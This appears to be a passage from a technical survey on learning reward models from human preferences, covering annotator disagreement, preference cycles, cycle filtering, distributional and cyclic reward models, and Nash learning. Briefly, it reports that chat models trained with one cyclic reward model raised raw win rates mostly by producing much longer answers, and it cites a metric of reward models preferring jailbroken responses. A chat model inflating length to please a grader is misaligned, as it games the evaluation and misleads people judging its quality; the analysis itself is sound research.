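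Disagreement over responses to an ambiguous prompt is useful because it suggests that a chat model should ask what the user means or cover both readings. In one HelpSteer2 prompt, for example, the user asks the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes the server and the other starts acting as one, and both interpretations are reasonable. A reward model that has learned only a confident preference for one response doesn't indicate that the prompt is ambiguous.

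Deletion could also reduce the training data on subjective topics. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu et al.) says that judges' inconsistencies are most common in creative writing. If so, a cycle filter removes more comparisons there than elsewhere. The paper's chat models showed no clear harm from this, as filtering changed their Arena-Hard writing scores by less than the variation between runs. But GPT-4.1 was the only grader, so the scores can't show whether the models now appeal to a narrower range of readers.

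*Two Minds Better Than One* provides clearer evidence of uneven losses from filtering. Its filter, which selects comparisons by model confidence instead of by cycles, lowered the accuracy of reward models trained on UltraFeedback by 12 points on safety prompts.

Some developers already discard contested pairs without looking for cycles. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* later released the individual votes for HelpSteer2 and one other dataset, so other researchers can measure what this kind of filtering removes.

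### Can a reward model learn from disagreement?

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) was an early attempt to train reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. The range should be wide when the score depends on something missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they used.

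They tested this on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs on helpfulness and honesty and others on harmlessness. They also measured how often each reward model scored a "jailbroken" response (harmful content drawn out by a trick prompt) above a safe one.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
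| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, pessimistic score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is the 1st percentile of a response's distribution, so it penalizes responses that do well on one criterion and badly on the other. Using it cut the jailbreak rate by more than half without reducing helpfulness. The model could penalize these responses only because it was trained on conflicting labels. A cycle filter would not have removed any of the HH-RLHF data, which has one pair per prompt, but the result shows that conflict between criteria can be worth keeping.

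Later tests on real disagreement between annotators were less encouraging. *Diverging Preferences* measured how well reward models built on Llama-3-8B could tell contested pairs from agreed ones. When a model is given one pair of each kind, random guessing identifies the contested one 50% of the time. Models with a single score scored 44% to 49%. The 2023 method reached 55% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, but it predicted preferences about 10 percentage points less accurately than standard models. An improved version, which also learned from ties and from how strongly people preferred a response, matched the standard models' accuracy and reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. The best result was 65%, from a model that predicted the spread of annotators' ratings on HelpSteer2.

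Keeping every vote made the single-score models less confident on both agreed and contested pairs, but no better at telling the two apart. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% for one trained on all the votes. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the figure fell from 66% to 58%. For a single-score reward model, then, the main loss from discarding dissent is probably in its overall level of confidence.

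*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes MixDPO, a method for chat models that averages predictions over a learned distribution of how sensitive people are to differences between responses. The paper also notes that disagreement may be legitimate, so a scale fitted to preference data does not necessarily measure annotation noise.

### Why anonymous votes hide the groups

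Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that it can be impossible to find the groups in the data and treat them separately when each person makes one anonymous choice between two responses, however many people take part.

The proof uses two groups with opposite tastes. Suppose half of the annotators score a short, a medium and a long answer at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2. The votes on every pair of answers split 50 to 50, just as they would if all the annotators chose at random.

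Asking people to pick a favorite from all three answers reveals the difference. The divided population picks the medium answer only 12% of the time, whereas people choosing at random would pick it a third of the time. In general, choices among three or more responses are enough to recover the distribution of tastes if rewards are a weighted sum of known features, the responses vary enough, and people's tastes don't affect which responses they see. Collecting many varied choices from each identified person would also work, but the number required grows with the number of weights in the reward model.

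Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with simulated annotators of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. They used a single choice from each annotator to train a group of chat models, each intended to serve one type. For the two opposite types, the best model in the group predicted preferences with 52% and 55% accuracy after training on two-way choices, and 58% for both after training on three-way choices. For the remaining type, three-way choices lowered accuracy slightly, from 65% to 63%. Models reached 71% to 77% when the annotators' types were known during training, so three-way choices recovered only part of the missing information.

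Even for one pair, an even split has several possible explanations. Everyone may be choosing at random, two halves may have firm and opposite preferences, or nobody may have a preference and the interface may be forcing a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way votes can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same people twice separates random choice from firm preferences:

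$$\text{stable disagreement} = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}})$$

Here $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two different annotators disagree about the pair, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one annotator gives conflicting answers when asked twice. If these are 50% and 10%, stable disagreement is 0.8 on a scale where 1 means that annotators split into two equal groups with opposite preferences and always give the same answer when asked again. If both rates are 50%, stable disagreement is 0. Letting annotators abstain shows how many have no preference.

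### The case for discarding

The override argument applies only if a person held the preference that the filter deleted. Most published cycle filters clean up verdicts from language-model judges. If a judge creates a cycle by picking whichever response comes first, the deleted verdict doesn't reflect anyone's values, and neither do the random errors that Liu and colleagues aim to remove. A judge's cycle could still reflect a real conflict between criteria. Deleting it would then hide the conflict, but it wouldn't override a person's vote.

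Keeping every vote doesn't protect minorities either. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average share of the vote, which is the Borda count. They imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would mostly rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and costs the others 1 point each. The average benefit is 1.2 points, but even with no cycles and no filtering, the reward model learns to rank the information lower because 80% of users vote against it.

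An unfiltered model can also rank one answer in a cycle first by a tiny margin. Suppose the medical example has 100 annotators, with 34 in the accuracy group and 33 in each of the others. A model fitted to all the votes gives A a 51% chance of beating C, and a model fitted after deleting "C beats A" gives it 80%. Both models rank A first, so a developer who uses either one to pick the best answer will get A.

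How the developer samples responses can also affect which group wins. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated political groups' preferences from 1,519 Pew survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* makes the broad claim that every technical choice in preference learning is also a choice about fairness.

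Shirali and colleagues also offer a more surprising defence of discarding contested comparisons. They aim to recover the average reward across types of user, and suppose that a representative of each type votes on every pair. If each type follows its own Bradley-Terry model, the unanimous votes alone are enough to recover that average. For example, suppose one type scores A 3 points above B and another scores B 1 point above A. Both representatives choose A 25.6% of the time and both choose B 3.5% of the time. The log of the ratio between these percentages is 2, which equals 3 − 1, and half of that is the average gap in A's favour.

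The other 71% of the votes are split, and this method discards them. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains a chat model directly on such votes must also ignore split votes to find the best policy for the average reward.

One study trained scalar reward models, as well as chat models, on unanimous labels, using HH-RLHF with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, the study redrew the simulated votes on each pair until all three types of user agreed, so no pair dropped out of the training data. Real annotators with firm views would never agree on some pairs.

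This argument supports discarding every contested comparison, but a cycle filter discards only some of them. In the medical example, no pair is unanimous, so the rule would discard all three comparisons and leave the answers unranked. A cycle filter would keep two of the comparisons, and the reward model would learn one group's ranking from them.

### Middle courses

A developer could group the comparisons by who made them or by the criterion used before looking for cycles. In the medical example, each group's judgments are consistent, so a filter applied to one group at a time would delete nothing. A cycle within one annotator's judgments, or within judgments on a single criterion, is also better evidence of a mistake than a cycle in pooled votes. The developer could then train a reward model for each group and average their scores, which Shirali and colleagues suggest as a way to use the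 contested data. This approach takes more training and storage, and it requires a record of who made each judgment or which criterion they used. It also requires enough judgments per group. For example, if three annotators each judge a different pair, none of them can produce a cycle alone.

A developer can repeat the judgments and delete only the cycles that disappear. Limiting the repeats to prompts with a cycle can keep the number of added judgments small. For example, if 8% of 10,000 prompts with four responses each contain a cycle, judging every pair on those prompts twice more adds 9,600 judgments to the original 60,000, or 16%. Keeping all the old and new judgments, including the outvoted ones, would also preserve the split that a calibrated model needs to learn.

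Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule that uses repeated judgments and abstentions to decide how to handle disagreement. Under this rule, a developer asks for more information if many people abstain, personalizes the response if few abstain but stable disagreement is high, and otherwise treats the disagreement as noise. The rule worked in simulations, but with the values they simulated, their formula guarantees the right decision on an individual pair with 95% confidence only after about 9,000 people have judged it twice. The guarantee is conservative, but a developer would probably still have to pool data from similar prompts.

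For a dataset with one anonymous judgment per pair, the safest option is probably to reduce the weight of the whole cycle. Halving the weight of all three comparisons keeps the scores of A, B and C equal and favors no group. It also reduces the prompt's influence on the rest of the model, which helps if the cycle was a mistake. Halving the weight of "C beats A" alone gives A a 58% chance of beating C, compared with 80% after deletion, but the developer still has to choose which group to favor.

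**The discarded prompts are worth keeping for evaluation.** Developers can use them to test whether filtering has made a reward model overconfident about contested pairs, which an ordinary benchmark may miss. They are less suitable for measuring accuracy. *Diverging Preferences* examined the 50 prompts it rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark graded by a language model. In 21 of them, the choice was between complying and refusing, and the grader preferred the complying response every time. The paper recommends removing such prompts from benchmarks of general ability, so developers should report results on them separately.

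The evaluation set should contain all the votes on each of these prompts, not just the deleted ones. In the medical example, a test on the A–C votes alone would favor a model that ranks C first, even though two thirds of the annotators prefer B to C.

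## Can a model learn from cycles instead of discarding them?

Researchers have built several preference models that can represent cycles. These models fit artificial cycles well, but nobody has shown that natural cycles help them predict new comparisons. On benchmarks, they mostly gain about one point, and the test labels contain no cycles. The text experiments measured accuracy or chat model quality, not calibration.

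### How far the impossibility result reaches

Any scalar reward model can match majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle. Liu and colleagues prove this in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. Their proof requires only that the preferred response gets the higher score, so replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with another curve would not help. The converse also holds if there are no ties. Without cycles, one response beats all the others, and ranking it first, setting it aside and repeating with the rest produces an order that matches every majority.

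They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Suppose at least three labelers each rank n responses, and every ranking is equally likely. Then

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. To see why, split the responses into separate groups of three. With three labelers, the majority vote in each group is cyclic one time in 18, independently of the other groups. Thirty responses make ten groups, and the chance that none is cyclic is (17/18)¹⁰, or 56%. With 300 responses, it is 0.3%. The true chance of avoiding every cycle is lower still, because cycles can also run between groups.

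The result extends to the Luce model, in which each response i has a positive weight $\lambda_i$ and a labeler builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. The result requires the weights to lie within fixed bounds, and its constants depend on those bounds and on the number of labelers.

This theorem supports weaker conclusions about people in general than it seems to. In the Luce model, a labeler ranks i above j with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley-Terry rule with $\log \lambda_i$ as the score. A scalar model can therefore reproduce the whole population's preferences perfectly. The cycles arise only because the panel is small, so they are the kind that advocates of filtering call noise.

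Whole populations can have cyclic majorities too. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and Liu and colleagues found in a simulation that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among those rankings produce a cycle. That figure applies if every division is equally likely, which may not be true of real populations.

### Representing responses as vectors

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* gives each response a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the simplest version of its General Preference Model (GPM), each vector has two numbers. The score for A = (a₁, a₂) against B = (b₁, b₂) is

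$$s(A \succ B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1, \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\bigl(s(A \succ B)\bigr)$$

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry. The probability that A is preferred to B and the probability that B is preferred to A therefore add up to 1, which rules out position bias. If the second number is 1 for every response, the score is a₁ − b₁ and the GPM becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

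Cycles are possible because the vectors can point in different directions around a circle. When they all have length 1, the score is the sine of the counterclockwise angle from A to B, so A beats any response less than half a turn counterclockwise from it. If the three medical answers are a third of a turn apart, each beats the next with a score of 0.87, which gives a probability of 70%. Multiplying the scores by 0.8 lowers this to 67%, which matches the two-to-one majorities.

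Longer vectors work the same way. The model computes a score from each pair of numbers and adds the scores, and with enough numbers it can reproduce any table of log odds. An extra layer weights each pair based on the prompt. The network processes each response once, so comparing every pair of ten responses takes ten runs, whereas a generative judge takes 45.

### Adding a scalar part

If the GPM gives each response a vector of only two numbers, it cannot represent both a cycle of three responses and a fourth response that beats them all. The vectors in a cycle must spread around the whole circle, but the vectors of the responses that any one response beats must lie within half of it. Vectors of four numbers can represent both.

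*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* goes further and claims that, for any fixed vector length, there is some cycle that can't be represented together with a response that beats all its members. The example in its proof doesn't establish this, because the proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance. The paper's own four-number construction can represent both the same cycle and a response that beats every member.

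Its proposed solution, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model, adds a scalar reward to the vector score:

$$s(A \succ B) = (r_A - r_B) + v_A^{\top} W v_B$$

Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the two vectors and $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix, so the last term is a GPM score. This split resembles the Hodge decomposition, but the network learns both parts from text. The vectors have length 1, which limits the cyclic part, so a large enough reward gap always decides the comparison.

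Suppose a fourth medical answer, D, has a reward of 2, while A, B and C each have a reward of 0. If the multiplier is still 0.8, the cyclic part can change a score by at most 0.8. D therefore beats each of the others with a score of at least 1.2, or a probability of at least 77%, and the cycle among A, B and C remains.

### Results on artificial cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tested the GPM on its artificial cycles from UltraFeedback. In each cycle, response A was rated above B on one criterion, B above C on another, and C above A on a criterion that completed the cycle. The researchers labeled each pair by the criterion that gave the winner needed for the cycle.

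The models were built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and trained on these labels. The GPM reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets, while the scalar model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. The paper compares the scalar results to random guessing, but a scalar model can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so its ceiling on complete cycles is 67%. The test pairs also came from the same few hundred examples as the training pairs, and the models trained on the data for 50 passes. The GPM's perfect score shows that it can store cycles, so it could also store accidental ones.

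*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* made the task harder by adding a fourth response that beat the other three. Accuracy first rose to about 75%, which is what a model gets by ranking the new response first and guessing on the other three comparisons. It then rose toward 100% as models learned the cycle. The HRC model reached about 75% sooner than a GPM with four numbers and ended with higher accuracy. A GPM with two numbers failed to learn the cycle.

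Neither experiment shows that natural cycles contain useful information, because the researchers created the cycles by switching criteria. A model could learn from natural cycles if human annotators change criteria in a similarly regular way, but not if they just make random mistakes.

### Gains on benchmarks without cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports a larger gain on RewardBench for a small model than for a bigger one. After training on about 80,000 Skywork comparisons, the scalar version of Gemma-2B averaged 74.9%. The GPM scored 5.6 points higher with four numbers per response and 7.4 points higher with six. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest gain was 1.3 points. Another version of the abstract gives a margin of up to 9.1%.

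Most of the small model's gain disappeared when *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trained the same kinds of models again on Skywork data.

| Starting model | Training run | Scalar | GPM, two numbers | GPM, four numbers | Best HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Original | 74.9% | 80.3% | 80.4% | – |
| Gemma-2B | Repeat | 79.8% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.6% | – |
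| Llama-3.1-8B | Repeat | 90.5% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 92.0% |

The GPM's scores barely changed, but the scalar Gemma model improved by five points, possibly because the repeat divided every model's scores by a temperature of 0.1 during training. The original paper mentions that setting only for the GPM.

Even the remaining gain is not evidence that the GPM benefits from modeling cycles. *RewardBench* (2024) describes each item as one prompt, one chosen response and one rejected response. Such data can't contain a cycle, so a scalar model could in principle get every item right. The GPM may do better because it has more parameters or is easier to train.

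If people trade off qualities in a circular way that recurs across prompts, a model that learns this pattern might also predict isolated pairs better. But a benchmark of isolated pairs cannot show whether the improvement came from learning the pattern or from the model's extra capacity.

RewardBench 2 has four responses to most prompts, but its labels can't contain a cycle either. They separate correct responses from incorrect ones and do not rank the incorrect ones against each other. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports these results:

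| Model | Gemma-2B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Gemma-2B, ties | Llama-3.1-8B, ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 55.9% | 70.1% | 37.3% | 73.5% |
| GPM, two numbers | 55.3% | 70.1% | 38.2% | 71.6% |
| GPM, four numbers | 56.4% | 69.7% | 37.3% | 73.5% |
| HRC, two numbers and a scalar | 57.6% | 71.0% | 39.2% | 74.5% |
| HRC, four numbers and a scalar | 57.1% | 70.7% | 39.2% | 74.5% |

The best HRC model beats the best alternative by 1.2 points with Gemma and 0.9 with Llama. The paper gives no error bars, and small design changes have effects of similar size. For example, letting the vectors vary in length raised the larger Llama version from 70.7% to 71.3%, above the best result for the full design.

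The paper presents the ties category as evidence that the HRC model handles complex preferences well. All scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, which suggests that the category has 102 prompts. If so, the HRC model leads the scalar model by two prompts with Gemma and one with Llama.

### Is the cyclic part really cyclic?

The HRC model separates rankings from cycles only if the vectors average to zero. Otherwise, the cyclic part also gives some responses a higher average score than others, which the scalar reward is supposed to do. When the researchers checked a Gemma model, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51). Before any weighting by the prompt, the cyclic part could therefore shift a response's average score by up to 0.53, while it could shift any single comparison by at most 1. The paper acknowledges that the cyclic part may capture some transitive signal.

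Its chat-model experiments suggest that the overlap is substantial. The chat models were trained for three rounds on feedback from an HRC model built on Llama-3.1-8B. In round $t$, the scalar part had weight $1+\lambda/\sqrt{t}$ and the cyclic part had weight $1-\lambda/\sqrt{t}$. The last column below is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| λ | Scalar weights in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Cyclic weights in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate |
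|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 33.1% |
| −2 | −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 3.00, 2.41, 2.15 | 37.3% |
| −1 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 2.00, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.7% |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 40.6% |
| 1 | 2.00, 1.71, 1.58 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.9% |

The best setting gave the cyclic part no weight in the first round and less than half its normal weight afterward. This mildly supports down-weighting cycles, although the setting also increased the weight of the scalar part.

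The result for λ = −2 is more surprising, because training penalized whatever the scalar part rewarded and the chat model still improved by four points. A purely cyclic signal has no overall winner, so the cyclic part probably contained much ordinary information about quality. If so, a gain from adding this part is weak evidence about cycles.

Some of the chat models' apparent improvement in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* came from longer answers. With GPT-4-turbo as the grader, replacing the scalar model with the GPM raised the raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but lowered the length-corrected win rate in 10 of them. In the most extreme case, answers averaged 3,249 tokens with the GPM and 1,969 with the scalar model.

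### Letting the data decide how much of a cycle to keep

The models above fit cycles whether or not the evidence for them is strong. Okahara and colleagues take a more cautious approach in their Bayesian intransitive Bradley-Terry model, which adds a term for every triangle of items:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\Bigl(s_i - s_j + \sum_{k} \Phi_{ijk}\Bigr)$$

The scores $s_i$ and $s_j$ describe the ranking, and $\Phi_{ijk}$ measures a circular tendency among i, j and k. In the medical example, the three scores are equal and the single Φ is 0.69. The full model can also use known features of each pair to explain part of a cycle.

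With ten items, the model has nine independent score gaps and 36 independent cyclic terms. The total of 45 equals the number of pairs, so the model could fit any set of win rates exactly, including those produced by chance. To prevent this, Okahara and colleagues use a horseshoe prior, which assumes that most cyclic terms are close to zero but lets a few be large when the data strongly support them. A cycle based on three judgments should therefore shrink toward zero, while one that persists over hundreds should remain. This is similar to reweighting cycles by the strength of the evidence for them.

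The model also estimates the probability that a consistent order exists. If the evidence doesn't support a full ranking, it can place items in ordered blocks and leave the order within each block open. In simulations, its uncertainty intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. The real data came from dominance contests among animals. Because the model has separate parameters for each item, it can't score a new piece of text.

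A model also cannot recover a preference between two items that nobody compared. If a filter deletes every judgment between A and C, only the prior and the other comparisons determine the prediction for that pair. Filtering before fitting removes the evidence needed to tell whether a cycle is real.

### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues, changes what the chat model tries to achieve. Ordinary RLHF looks for responses with high scores. Nash learning looks for a policy, meaning a chat model's probabilities of giving each response, that no other policy can beat more than half the time. It has three steps:

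1. Train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer.
2. Define the win rate of policy π against policy π′ as the average predicted preference when each policy supplies one response.
3. Find the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In practice, the objective also includes penalties for moving too far from the starting model.

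For the medical answers, the solution gives each one a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose two-thirds of its comparisons to one that always gave C. When the majorities are unequal, the answers get unequal shares. In the thirty-judgment example, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%, so the solution gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%.

Deleting the A–C judgments can change this policy completely. The preference model may then predict that A beats C. In that case A would beat both alternatives, and the solution would be to give A every time.

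Other cycles don't affect the final policy. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, Nash learning's solution is a single response exactly when that response beats every other one. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. Nash learning always gives the fourth response, and deleting a comparison within the cycle would not change that as long as the fourth response still beat the other three.

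The size of the cyclic part also matters. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, prove that Nash learning and reward-based training give the same policy when each pair's score is the difference between two rewards. When the scores are close to such differences, the first round of a natural training algorithm for Nash learning almost matches reward-based training that uses each response's average score against the starting model's responses as its reward. The cyclic remainder adds a small correction from the second round on. Switching methods should therefore make little difference when the data is weakly cyclic.

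Koriyama and Liang also note that Nash learning is more pessimistic than reward-based training, because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent. A chat model's users are not opponents, so it isn't obvious that this is the right goal.

### What cyclic models imply for filtering

Cyclic models can be used to test whether deleting cycles discards useful information. If a model with a cyclic part predicts held-out comparisons better than an equally large model without one, then natural cycles contain signal that a filter would remove. If the cyclic part doesn't help, deletion probably reduces accuracy only slightly, although it can still make a model overconfident by removing too many comparisons in which the lower-ranked response won. Benchmark results so far don't settle this, because the benchmarks' labels contain no cycles and the cyclic part can also encode ordinary ranking information.

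A cycle could also be real but impossible to predict from the text. The same annotators might repeat it whenever they judged one prompt, for reasons that don't apply to any other prompt. Repeated judgments would confirm the cycle, but a neural model could not use it to predict preferences on new prompts.
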